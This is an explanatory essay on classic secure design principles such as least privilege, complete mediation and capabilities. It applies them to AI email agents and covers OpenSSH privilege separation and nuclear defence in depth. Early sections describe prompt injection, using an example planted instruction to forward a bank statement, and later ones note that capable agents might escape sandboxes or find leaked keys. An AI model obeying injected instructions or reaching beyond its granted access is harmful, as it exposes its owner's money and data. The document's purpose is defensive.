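# Secure design principles as protection against unanticipated flaws in software and AI agents

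## The eight principles and the problem they answer

Secure design principles are general rules for building computer systems so that a mistake or an attack can do only limited harm. Most security work consists of finding and repairing particular flaws, but these principles also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. The best-known set is the eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Programmers still use several of the principles' names, especially "least privilege". The same principles apply to AI agents, which read mail, edit files and spend money on someone's behalf.

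### A requirement that tests cannot confirm

The tutorial dealt with computers shared by people with different access rights. In an airline's booking system, for example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A secure system has to stop every unauthorised attempt to read information, change it, or prevent legitimate users from accessing it.

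Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use of information a "negative kind of requirement", which is hard to verify. A tester can confirm that a reservation system cancels bookings by cancelling one. But to confirm that no reservation agent can ever obtain the passenger list, the tester would have to try every sequence of commands and every malformed input, including while the machine is restarting or partly broken. Failed break-in attempts show only that those particular attempts don't work. Proof would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

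By 1975, testers had tried to penetrate many general-purpose systems, and in every one an ordinary user could write a program that gained unauthorized access to information. Even systems built with security as an important goal had such flaws. Researchers were working on construction methods that would systematically exclude flaws, but no complete method yet existed for large general-purpose systems. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that, without such methods, experience had provided some useful principles.

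They claimed only that the principles tend to reduce "both the number and the seriousness of any flaws". Careful inspection lowers the number of flaws but doesn't limit how serious the remaining ones are. Restricting what a program may access makes flaws less serious, including those nobody anticipated, because a program cannot misuse access it does not have.

### An email assistant and the words for its parts

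An email assistant might have access to its owner's mail, files and bank payments. The owner might type a request in ordinary English, such as to find the invoices in her inbox and pay those that are due. The assistant is built around a *language model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. The model can only produce text, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that search mail, open a file or send a payment. When the model's output contains a request to run one of these functions, known as a *tool call*, the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps.

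The owner's request and the contents of her mail both reach the model as text, and any stranger can write to her. In a *prompt injection*, the model wrongly follows part of such a message as an instruction, such as the sentence "forward the latest bank statement to this address". Saltzer and Schroeder considered the biggest complication of a shared computer to be that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user". Here the legitimate user is the assistant, acting on an intruder's words. The negative requirement also applies, because the developers can send the assistant a thousand hostile messages, watch it ignore them all, and still not know what it will do with the next one.

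The older vocabulary is the easiest way to describe what protects the bank account from that message. A *privilege* is permission to perform an operation on a resource. Reading the inbox is one privilege, and sending mail from it is another. A *principal* is any person, program or agent that holds privileges. In the glossary of the 1975 tutorial, the principal is also "the unit of accountability", so it matters whether the assistant has its own identity. If it logs in as its owner, the bank cannot tell its payments from hers.

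A system can record privileges with the resource or with the holder. An *access control list* is kept with the resource and lists the principals that may use it. The list for the folder of tax returns might include the owner but not the assistant. A *capability* is an unforgeable ticket, kept by the holder, that identifies a resource and lets whoever presents the ticket use it. The owner could leave the assistant off every list and give it a capability for one folder.

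A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. Mail software needed sandboxes long before language models did. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* use the mail server sendmail as an example. An intruder who broke into sendmail gained control of the whole machine, so the slides recommend running it in a limited environment with access only to the mail subsystem.

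The *trusted computing base* consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from the US standards institute NIST includes hardware, firmware and software. For the assistant, the base includes the operating system, the sandbox and the code that checks tool calls. It also includes the language model if only the model's judgement can stop a payment from going out.

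### The eight principles

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is common engineering advice, but it is especially important for protection because a mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, when people do not try improper paths. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is hopeless if the code is large and intricate. The slides give an example of how an extra feature can make a system unsafe. Some file-transfer servers let remote users run the archiving program tar, which was harmless until people installed a version with an option for running other commands.

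Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and this default leaves those objects closed. Mistakes are also more likely to come to light, because a user whom the system wrongly refuses will complain, while an intruder whom it wrongly admits has reason to keep quiet. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the principle with the back door of a shop, locked to anyone outside but fitted with a panic lock for emergencies.

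*Complete mediation* means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the "primary underpinning" of a protection system. The checks must also cover start-up, crash recovery and maintenance, which designers easily overlook, and they require a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. The principle is also a reason to distrust schemes that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks. If a system checks authority only when a file is opened, a colleague who already has the file open can keep reading it after the owner withdraws access. A reference monitor is a mechanism that makes all these checks, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

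*Open design* means that protection must not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. It should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Reviewers and sceptical customers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it. Secrecy is also unrealistic for a system that thousands of people possess. Some specialists with a military background disagreed, arguing that a secret design makes intrusion harder and more likely to be detected. Smith gives an example that supports open design. The US National Security Agency resisted open designs for decades but now encrypts classified information with a published standard developed through a public process.

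*Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and the email assistant could follow it by preparing payments that go out only when the owner confirms them on her phone.

*Least privilege* gives every program and user only the privileges their job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unforeseen ways, and so the number that investigators must audit after misuse. An assistant that only sorts mail does not need the privilege of making payments, and without it, even a successful prompt injection cannot make the assistant send money.

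*Least common mechanism* means minimising the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Information can leak between users through anything they share, and shared machinery must satisfy all of them, which is harder than satisfying a few. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend that, where there is a choice, designers put a function in a library that each user runs as his own rather than in the supervisor, the privileged program that serves everyone. A user who doubts the function can then replace it.

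*Psychological acceptability* requires protection to be easy enough for people to apply routinely. The protection should also match their own idea of what they want to protect, because they will make errors if they have to translate that idea into a very different language. According to the slides, staff who must change their password every week will soon write it on a note stuck to the monitor.

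### Two more, with reservations

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further principles from physical security and warned that they apply only imperfectly to computers. The first, *work factor*, is to compare the effort of defeating a mechanism with the attacker's resources. This effort is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, so someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. But many protection mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. An intruder then waits for a hardware fault or searches for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

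The second is *compromise recording*, which means producing reliable evidence of losses that a system cannot prevent. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet provides such evidence, because a thief has to damage the cabinet to get in. The evidence lets the victim respond, as when an army that knows the enemy has read its plan draws up another. But a break-in to a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever intruder can erase the records of it.

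Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. If part of a design violates a principle, the designers should review that part and either deal with the problem or make sure it is unimportant.

### The origin in Multics

The list grew out of Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT that served many users from one computer. Its designers planned the system between 1964 and 1967, and controlled sharing of information was one of their original goals. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, conceded that the team put the principles into words only later, during the project.

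The list also changed from one paper to the next. An August 1973 version, Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, has seven principles, beginning with the advice that every designer should know the system's protection objectives. The July 1974 version has five. The 1975 tutorial left out the advice about objectives, brought back simplicity, which the 1974 version had omitted, and added two new principles, separation of privilege and least common mechanism.

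Multics did not follow all of its own principles. It let a file's owner admit everyone on a project except one member, which is access by exclusion. Saltzer kept this feature because listing everyone else was clumsy. He thought it much more serious that 300 of some 2,000 program modules sat in the most protected area, where an error in any one of them might defeat the whole protection system. He estimated that each module had about 200 lines, for a total of roughly 60,000, too many and too intricate for anyone to audit line by line. Saltzer explained that so much code was there because it had been cheaper to put functions there, the team had hurried to get a first version running, and nobody had analysed some subsystems closely enough to separate the parts that needed protection. He believed that restructuring and better hardware could shrink the code in this area, perhaps tenfold.

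*Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) gives an outside view of Multics, the system behind the principles. A vulnerability assessment in the 1970s had found significant weaknesses in Multics, although Karger and Schell judged it more secure than its contemporaries and than the systems of 2002. They considered any single flaw less important than the assessment's demonstration that malicious software, such as a hidden trap door, could subvert the protection mechanism. This mixed record fits the modest claim of 1975.

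### Which principles entered common practice

In 2012 Richard Smith, who wrote a security textbook, revisited the eight principles and found that five still thrive: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Least common mechanism survives more by accident than by intention. Users who distrusted each other once shared computers because computers were expensive, and they stopped when prices fell.

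The other three had dropped out of common practice. Economy of mechanism declined because companies sell new versions by adding features, and every feature adds complexity. Free software has gone through much the same cycle. Psychological acceptability matters more than it once did, but cost often takes priority. Smith calls complete mediation "sensible but obsolete" because modern networks spread the access decision over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. This judgment concerns network traffic, however, and Smith notes that operating systems still tend to check a user against a file's permissions.

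The two doubtful principles proved more useful than first expected. Work factor underlies the demand for longer passwords and encryption keys, and compromise recording is now routine, in the form of event logs and audits.

Smith's evidence is his reading of the field as a practitioner, not a measurement. He reviewed twelve textbooks from the previous ten years, along with curriculum standards and later lists of principles. Almost all the textbooks recognise least privilege, which shows that it is widely taught but not whether programmers follow it. Later lists have often fared worse than the original. *Security Design Principles*, the longer version of Smith's article, describes a set of 33 principles that a NIST team began in 2001. One was to isolate systems open to the public from critical resources, which companies that depend on internet sales cannot do.

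Smith's result of five out of eight is also less reassuring than it looks, because the principles depend on one another. Least privilege restricts a program only if something checks what the program does, as complete mediation requires. People can trust the checking code only if it is small enough for someone to have read it, which is why economy of mechanism matters. By Smith's account, practitioners kept least privilege but neglected the two principles needed to enforce it.

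## How a limit on access bounds the damage from an unknown flaw

The full argument for least privilege concerns one component of a larger system, such as the part of the email assistant that sorts incoming mail. The component's *reach* is everything it could read, change or destroy if an intruder controlled it completely. The argument runs as follows:

1. A boundary, such as a sandbox, confines the component to its privileges even when an intruder controls it.
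2. Those privileges are the ones the designers meant to grant.
3. The worst use of those privileges would cost the owner no more than a certain amount.
4. Therefore a takeover of the component costs the owner no more than that amount, whichever flaw let the intruder in.

The conclusion covers unknown flaws because it does not depend on how the intruder got in. Designers can list the things worth protecting and the privileges each component holds by examining the system. They don't need a list of possible attacks, which nobody could complete. The argument therefore provides *scenario-independent assurance*, meaning grounds for confidence that damage will stay within a stated limit, whichever flaw or attack occurs.

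Researchers have proved a version of this mathematically for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices). *seL4 enforces integrity* describes the proof of two properties that limit what the system can do. Integrity means that programs can make only the changes that a written policy allows. Authority confinement means that programs cannot spread privileges among themselves further than the policy permits.

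The same reasoning appears in work on AI agents. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent receives its task as text, so software can work out which permissions the task requires when someone assigns it. An agent cannot misuse a password or key it never receives, however sophisticated its reasoning, so the paper concludes that this protection should last as agents become more capable. This is plausible for the access an agent is given, but a more capable agent may be better at gaining further access by finding a hole in its sandbox or a key that someone left in a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly recommends isolating agents while they run as well as restricting their permissions to the current task.

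### A formula for the expected loss

Boundaries sometimes fail, and a simple formula takes this into account:

E[L] = Σ pᵢ[(1 − q)vᵢ + qV]

The expected loss, E[L], is the average loss over many identical systems in some period, such as a year. In that period, an intruder takes over component i with probability pᵢ. The value within the component's reach is vᵢ, the total value in the system is V, and q is the chance that the boundary fails once an intruder controls the component. A takeover leads to a loss of vᵢ if the boundary holds and V if it fails. The formula weights each loss by its probability and adds up the results for all the components.

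Suppose a system has ten components, each with a 2% chance of takeover and access to 10 of the system's total value of 100. Without boundaries, every takeover causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20. If boundaries fail one time in twenty, the average loss per takeover is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, and the expected loss drops to 2.9. If they fail half the time, the expected loss is 11.

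| Chance that a boundary fails (q) | Average cost of a takeover | Expected loss by the formula | Expected loss without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boundaries) | 100 | 20 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The formula is an approximation for small p, because it counts an asset's loss twice when two intruders can reach it. The last column corrects for this, assuming that takeovers and boundary failures are independent and that the components' reaches don't overlap. Without boundaries, for example, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%.

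The formula is useful even though nobody knows p for undiscovered flaws, because in this example the proportion of the loss that boundaries prevent doesn't depend on p. Boundaries that fail one time in twenty reduce the expected loss to 14.5% of what it would be without them, whether p is 0.02 or 0.002. To do as well without boundaries, the developers would have to prevent about six out of every seven takeovers.

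The expected loss depends heavily on the boundary's reliability. With q = 0.05, only one takeover in twenty escapes the boundary, but these escapes account for a third of the expected loss. Once q exceeds about 0.09, they account for more than half, and cutting privileges further does little to reduce the total. With q = 0.5, halving every component's reach lowers the expected loss only from 11 to 10.5. Even with q = 0.05, the chance of losing everything is about 1%.

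### Where the premises can fail

Several boundaries may fail for the same reason. Suppose each component sits inside two nested sandboxes, and each sandbox fails in one takeover out of 20. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one takeover out of 400, and the expected loss drops from 2.9 to about 2.05. But if both sandboxes depend on the same kernel, a single kernel flaw may open both, and the second sandbox then adds almost no protection. Intruders also differ in skill, and those who can take over a component are more likely than most to know a way through its boundary. So q should be the failure rate against those intruders, which may be much higher than the rate against everyone who tries.

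Someone may also set the privileges wrongly. If one of the ten components mistakenly has access to everything, the expected loss with q = 0.05 rises from 2.9 to 4.6, even though every boundary still works. Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. The developers of seL4 explain that their guarantees apply only to a correctly configured system. For integrity to hold, for instance, isolated components must not have write access to each other. The developers therefore provide a language for describing who has access to what, and a program that sets up the system from that description.

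An intruder can do harm without crossing any boundary, for example by making an assistant that may read and send mail forward its owner's private letters to a stranger. Limiting access still bounds the damage, because a component's reach includes the worst permitted use of every privilege, but that worst use is hard to estimate. One reason is that losses accumulate. With a payment limit of £50 a day, an intruder can take £1,500 in a month if nobody notices. Another is that people and programs trust what the component produces. A mail sorter that cannot make payments can still put a forged invoice at the top of the inbox, where the owner may pay it. A component that can steer another therefore has at least the other's reach.

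### The claim in a safety case

A *safety case*, which security engineers often call an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenGov Asia, the latest guidance on engineering trustworthy systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts fresh emphasis on the evidence developers need to build one. NIST says the purpose of such engineering is to protect people's assets from loss. This suits the argument that limiting access bounds the damage, because it starts from assets rather than attacks.

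For an email assistant that can make small payments, the main claim might be that if an intruder takes full control of the assistant, then in at least 95% of cases the owner loses no more than the privacy of one inbox and £50 a day. Several smaller claims would have to support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of assets is complete | An inventory of accounts, files and keys | A valuable file that nobody listed |
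| The assistant has only the privileges on the list | Settings read from the running system | A working key to a second account |
| The boundary holds in at least 95 takeovers out of 100 | Attacks from inside the sandbox and the record of past flaws | A higher rate of escape |
| No single fault opens both the sandbox and the payment check | A map of everything that both depend on | A password or kernel flaw that defeats both |
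| Permitted actions cost no more than stated | An estimate of the worst use, including its effects on people who trust the assistant | A larger loss with every boundary intact |

The table contains no evidence that the language model behaves well. Such evidence might lower the estimated chance of a takeover, but the main claim assumes that a takeover has already happened.

### The precedent in nuclear safety

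Nuclear engineers have long had to protect people from accidents that nobody foresaw. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, their main method of calculating risk, analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each through the possible successes and failures of equipment and staff, and add up the frequencies of the bad outcomes. The total leaves out any accident the analysts did not think of.

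Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this problem *completeness uncertainty* in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts may know about some of the gaps, for example that they have not modelled earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. They can deal with a known gap by a "bounding analysis", which assumes the worst credible outcome of the missing event and checks that even this would hardly change the total risk. An outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe in it and it has a sound technical basis, so the method works only for dangers that experts can already describe.

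Drouin and colleagues write that unknown ways of failing cannot be analysed, probabilistically or otherwise. The regulator relies instead on defence in depth (several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster), safety margins (strength or capacity beyond what the expected conditions require) and monitoring of how the plant performs. A reactor's containment, the sealed structure around it, is the closest equivalent of a sandbox. It is meant to keep radioactive material in after the core is damaged, whatever the cause.

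Engineers disagreed about how much of this protection to require. The US nuclear regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed the question in a letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues described two schools of thought. *Structuralists* design a plant by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They require a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely it seems that anyone will need them. *Rationalists* set numerical limits on risk, calculate whether the plant meets them, and then add layers of defence to compensate for uncertainty in the calculation.

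In the letter's example, if core damage occurs no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, a containment that fails in about half of such accidents is generally good enough to meet the safety goal for prompt deaths. That failure rate corresponds to q in the formula above. A strict rationalist might even find that a plant met its target with no containment. The committee did not want to go that far, and proposed limiting uncertainty as well as risk. A plant whose estimate of large releases was acceptable but too uncertain would need a better containment or a lower estimated risk.

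Experience up to 1999 supported both schools. The structuralist approach had served the industry well, but it sometimes imposed excessive burdens and missed some important accidents that probabilistic analysis later revealed. The committee complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had held up sensible changes, including rules for digital control systems. But the probabilistic calculations had gaps too. Models of fires at nuclear plants did not include damage from smoke, so the committee suggested simply requiring barriers against smoke. Sorensen and colleagues admitted that neither school had a reliable way to tell when a plant had enough defence in depth. They proposed structuralism for the main lines of defence and rationalism for the details, and expected rationalism to provide the stronger foundation eventually.

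US regulators have so far kept the structuralist rule. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a new set of reactor regulations, uses risk calculations extensively but still requires defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty. For most types of accident, the safety analysis must not rely on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

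For software, a structuralist would put every component that handles strangers' data in a sandbox, however well it had done in tests. A rationalist would ask how much the sandbox reduced the expected loss and whether it was worth the cost. The structuralist has the better case where p is unknown and V is large, because the rationalist then has little information for estimating the expected loss. But in both reactors and software, layers of defence help only to the extent that they fail independently. The OECD NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi raised questions about how effective defence in depth was. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Software also faces intruders who look for the weakest boundary, a difficulty that reactors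 mostly lack.

### Herley's objection

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that much security advice is impossible to prove wrong. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks it. But as with Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement, no observation can show that a system is secure, although a break-in can show that it is not. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but even this does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary.

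The weaker claim that a measure *improves* security has much the same problem. If people who adopt it fare no better than others, its supporters can reply that it hasn't been needed yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. As a result, Herley argued, people can add measures to the list of recommendations after every new attack, but they can't use any observation to remove one, and they have no systematic way to rank them. The list can even become impossible to follow. Someone who gave each of 100 accounts its own random 40-bit password would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

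"No program is secure without least privilege" and "no reactor is safe without a containment" are claims that a measure is necessary, the kind Herley criticised. But he accepted that observation can refute claims that a measure is sufficient, or that it improves results under stated conditions. The bounding argument can take either form. As a claim of sufficiency, it is that once an intruder controls a component, the boundary is enough to keep the loss below a certain amount. A single larger loss would count against that claim.

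The claim that a boundary limits losses *if it holds* is close to true by definition, because the designers can explain any loss above the limit by saying that the boundary failed. To make the claim testable, they have to say in advance how often the boundary will fail, as the safety case for the email assistant does. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. For a boundary, the counterexamples are escapes, and researchers can look for them in three ways.

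### Three ways to test a boundary

One way is for researchers to collect past flaws from similar software, imagine each one in the corresponding component of the new design, and work out what an intruder could have reached by exploiting it. Because they treat every flaw as a takeover, they can estimate v and q without knowing p. This takes little work and can cover hundreds of flaws. But the designers may have known about the same flaws and built the boundaries to suit them, so a good result is weak evidence that the design would limit the damage from flaws nobody anticipated. The researchers also have to judge what would have happened rather than observe it.

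Researchers can avoid the first of these problems by counting only flaws discovered after the designers set the boundaries. For each flaw, they check whether it let an intruder reach more than the component's stated limits allow. They could apply this test to OpenSSH, a remote-login program whose developers split it into parts with different privileges. Evidence accumulates slowly, however. If flaws are independent, researchers need 59 in a row without an escape to be 95% confident that q is below 0.05. After 20 such flaws, q could still be as high as 0.14 at the same confidence level. The count also omits flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

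The third way to test the boundary is a live attack. Researchers give skilled attackers full control of a component, explain the design to them, and offer a reward for causing any loss outside what the component is permitted to access. Other attackers attempt the same on a copy of the system without the boundary. The difference between the two results shows what the boundary contributes, which normal operation does not reveal.

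If the attackers fail, the result applies only to people with the same skill and time. A hundred failed attempts on one sandbox all test the same code, so they are not a hundred independent trials. Once somebody finds a way out and shares it, q for that sandbox may jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and stay there until the developers fix the flaw.

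## Least privilege and the splitting of programs

A component's reach depends on its privileges. Engineers often set these out in an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object. The example below is a simplified matrix for a shared computer in the 1970s. Its compiler translates programmers' code into instructions the machine can run.

| | Alice's files | Usage statistics | Billing records |
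|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, a customer | read, write | none | none |
| The compiler | none | write | write |
| The accounting program | none | read | read, write |

The column for an object is its access control list. The row for a principal shows the capabilities it would hold in a capability system. The two contain the same information, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they lead to different systems. The table doesn't show how entries change over time or how a program refers to the object it wants. Access control lists have to name the principals, which is difficult if principals constantly appear and disappear, so in practice such systems have rows for user accounts and not for individual running programs. A game that Alice starts has all her privileges, including access to her tax return. A capability system can give every running program its own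 row.

An administrator can apply least privilege to such a table by deleting entries that a program does not need, such as the compiler's right to change the billing records. A programmer can also apply it by splitting a program into parts, each with its own row, so that the part most exposed to strangers has few privileges or none.

### The confused deputy

Deleting entries is not enough if a program needs a privilege but can be tricked into using it for the wrong person. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

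Tymshare's compiler could write debugging information to any file the customer named. It also recorded which features of the programming language people used in a statistics file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging information to it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

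Hardy could not find a satisfactory check to add to the compiler. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some people were entitled to send it to the compiler's own directory. Blocking output only to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Taking away the compiler's access to the billing records would have protected them, but a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file, and the compiler had to be able to write to it.

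The compiler was a confused deputy because it had some privileges from Tymshare and others from the customer, and no way to separate them. This is the danger of *ambient authority*, meaning privileges that a program can use without specifying which one it is using or on whose behalf. The compiler requested a file by name, and the operating system granted the request if any of the compiler's privileges allowed it. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

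Capabilities remove the ambiguity. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging file. Each capability identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so the compiler only has to use the correct one for each kind of output. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot supply one, even if they know the file's name.

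*File descriptors* in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, are close to capabilities. They are numbers that stand for files a program already has open. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* use them to solve Hardy's problem. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the file's descriptor to the compiler, which no longer needs to open files by name.

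Capabilities do not prevent every attack of this kind. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Suppose a web server holds a capability for a database and copies into it whatever visitors type in a form. A visitor doesn't hold the capability but controls what the server writes with it. Attackers use this in SQL injection, where text typed into a form runs as a database command.

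Rajani and colleagues could guarantee that capabilities stopped all confused-deputy attacks only by restricting the language so much that it became useless for almost all practical purposes. They also studied another defence, which labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write the value to any object that source may not change. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and holds its owner's privileges can be confused about both which object to use and what to write to it.

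### How OpenSSH divides its work

The best-known split program is OpenSSH, the remote-login software. Its server accepts connections from anyone on the internet and has to interpret complicated data from them before authenticating them. It also needs the privileges of the *superuser*, the Unix account that can do anything on the machine, throughout each connection. Originally the whole server ran with these privileges, so a serious error anywhere in it could give a stranger complete control of the machine.

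Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server into two processes, which are running programs with separate memory. A connection goes through these steps:

1. The server starts a process called the *monitor*, which keeps the superuser's privileges for as long as the connection lasts.
2. The monitor starts a child process, which gives up its privileges. The child switches to an otherwise unused account and makes an empty, read-only directory the only part of the file system it can see. It then handles all the network traffic.
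3. When the child needs something that requires privilege, such as a password check, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor carries out the request only if its table allows that request at that stage.
4. When the monitor has accepted the user's login, the child passes on the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which takes on the user's identity and continues the session.
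5. The new child has the user's ordinary privileges. It still sends requests to the monitor for the few remaining privileged tasks, such as opening a terminal.

The table of requests is short and changes as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only two things, once each: the numbers it needs to set up encryption, and a digital signature that proves the server's identity. After that, it may only ask to look up a user name. It may submit a password or another proof of identity only after that lookup. If the child sends a request that is not allowed, the monitor shuts down, which ends the connection.

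The monitor sends the child signatures made with the server's private key, but never the key itself. An intruder who controls the child can therefore misuse the key during the connection but cannot steal it. The monitor also checks whether a login has succeeded, rather than relying on the child's report.

The change of identity was the hardest part to build. Unix has no portable way for an unprivileged process to become another user, so the first child has to exit. Its replacement needs the encryption keys, message counters, unprocessed data and compression state to continue the connection. An intruder could have corrupted any of these, so the new child unpacks them instead of the monitor. The monitor does the privileged work of opening a terminal and passes the child a file descriptor, which lets the child use that terminal but not open others.

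Splitting the server meant changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and adding about 3,000. The split had almost no effect on speed. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and an uncompressed transfer of a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. These differences are smaller than the measurement error.

### Testing the two-thirds estimate

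After the split, 17,589 lines of code ran without special privilege and 8,391 with it, counting the outside libraries the server used. Provos and colleagues reasoned that if errors are spread fairly evenly over the code, the split would stop about two thirds of them from giving an intruder extra privileges. More than half of the privileged code came from outside OpenSSH, including 4,109 lines from the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSH itself supplied 3,403 lines.

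They checked the design against five known flaws and found that it would have contained all five. Three could have let a stranger become superuser without logging in, and the other two could have let an ordinary user become superuser after login. One of the first three was in the compression library zlib, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. In the split server, the same flaws give the stranger only an unprivileged process and the user only the privileges he already had.

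Some of the five flaws were discovered only after the program had been split, so the designers could not have planned the split around them. The most serious was an error in the code for challenge-response logins, in which the server sends a question that only the right user can answer. The public security alert about that error recommended privilege separation.

In a 2007 talk, *Security Measures in OpenSSH*, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller reported that the split had made all but one of the bugs since early 2002 less critical. The monitor also repeats the checks on each login, which he said had prevented two critical bugs. Miller did not list the bugs he counted, and as a developer of OpenSSH he was not a neutral judge.

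Later flaws appeared in both the monitor and the child. OpenSSH's list of security problems includes a 2006 weakness in the monitor that would have let an intruder who already controlled the child fake a successful login, but nobody knew of a flaw that would give an intruder that control. A memory-handling error that the developers fixed in 2023 was in the child. They did not think anyone could exploit it, and on most major systems the child also ran inside a further sandbox.

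These cases are too few to confirm or refute a figure of two thirds, which could be too low or too high. The child interprets strangers' data, where attackers can most easily reach a mistake, so its share of the dangerous flaws may exceed its share of the lines. But both processes use the same code to manage data in memory. Miller noted that attackers could use a flaw in this shared code against the monitor as well as the child, and that developers had found flaws there before.

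Even if the estimate is right, the server is not necessarily two-thirds safer, because an intruder needs only one usable flaw in the privileged part. The split therefore helps most when flaws are rare. If a server has five exploitable flaws, each with an independent two-thirds chance of being in the child, the chance that none is in the privileged part is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

An intruder may also get something valuable without becoming superuser. Marchenko and Karp, computer scientists at University College London, found an attack that disclosed sensitive data despite OpenSSH's privilege separation. Provos and colleagues had acknowledged that an intruder in the child process could use up the server's computing resources or open network connections to other machines that trusted the server.

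### The flaw in the privileged part

On 1 July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in OpenSSH (CVE-2024-6387) that let a stranger take complete control of the machine. Its advisory, *regreSSHion* (2024), traces the flaw to the timer that disconnects clients who take too long to log in. After two minutes, the timer interrupted whatever the server was doing and wrote to the system log. On many Linux systems, the logging functions are not safe to run in the middle of certain other operations, such as rearranging memory. An attacker who timed the interruption precisely could exploit the half-finished operation to run his own instructions.

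In the laboratory, the attack took Qualys six to eight hours on average against a then-current 32-bit version of Linux. The company had not yet completed an attack on the more common 64-bit systems, which are harder targets. Privilege separation did not help because the faulty routine ran in server code that, according to the advisory, "is not sandboxed and runs with full privileges".

The developers had already fixed this error once, after the researcher Mark Dowd reported it in 2006, by making the routine exit without using the unsafe functions. In October 2020, a change to the logging code accidentally removed the line that did this, and the error returned. Qualys also attacked a version from 2005 that already had privilege separation, and gained superuser access after about a week of attempts on average. The split had therefore left this hole open from the start, although Qualys knew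 of nobody who had exploited it before.

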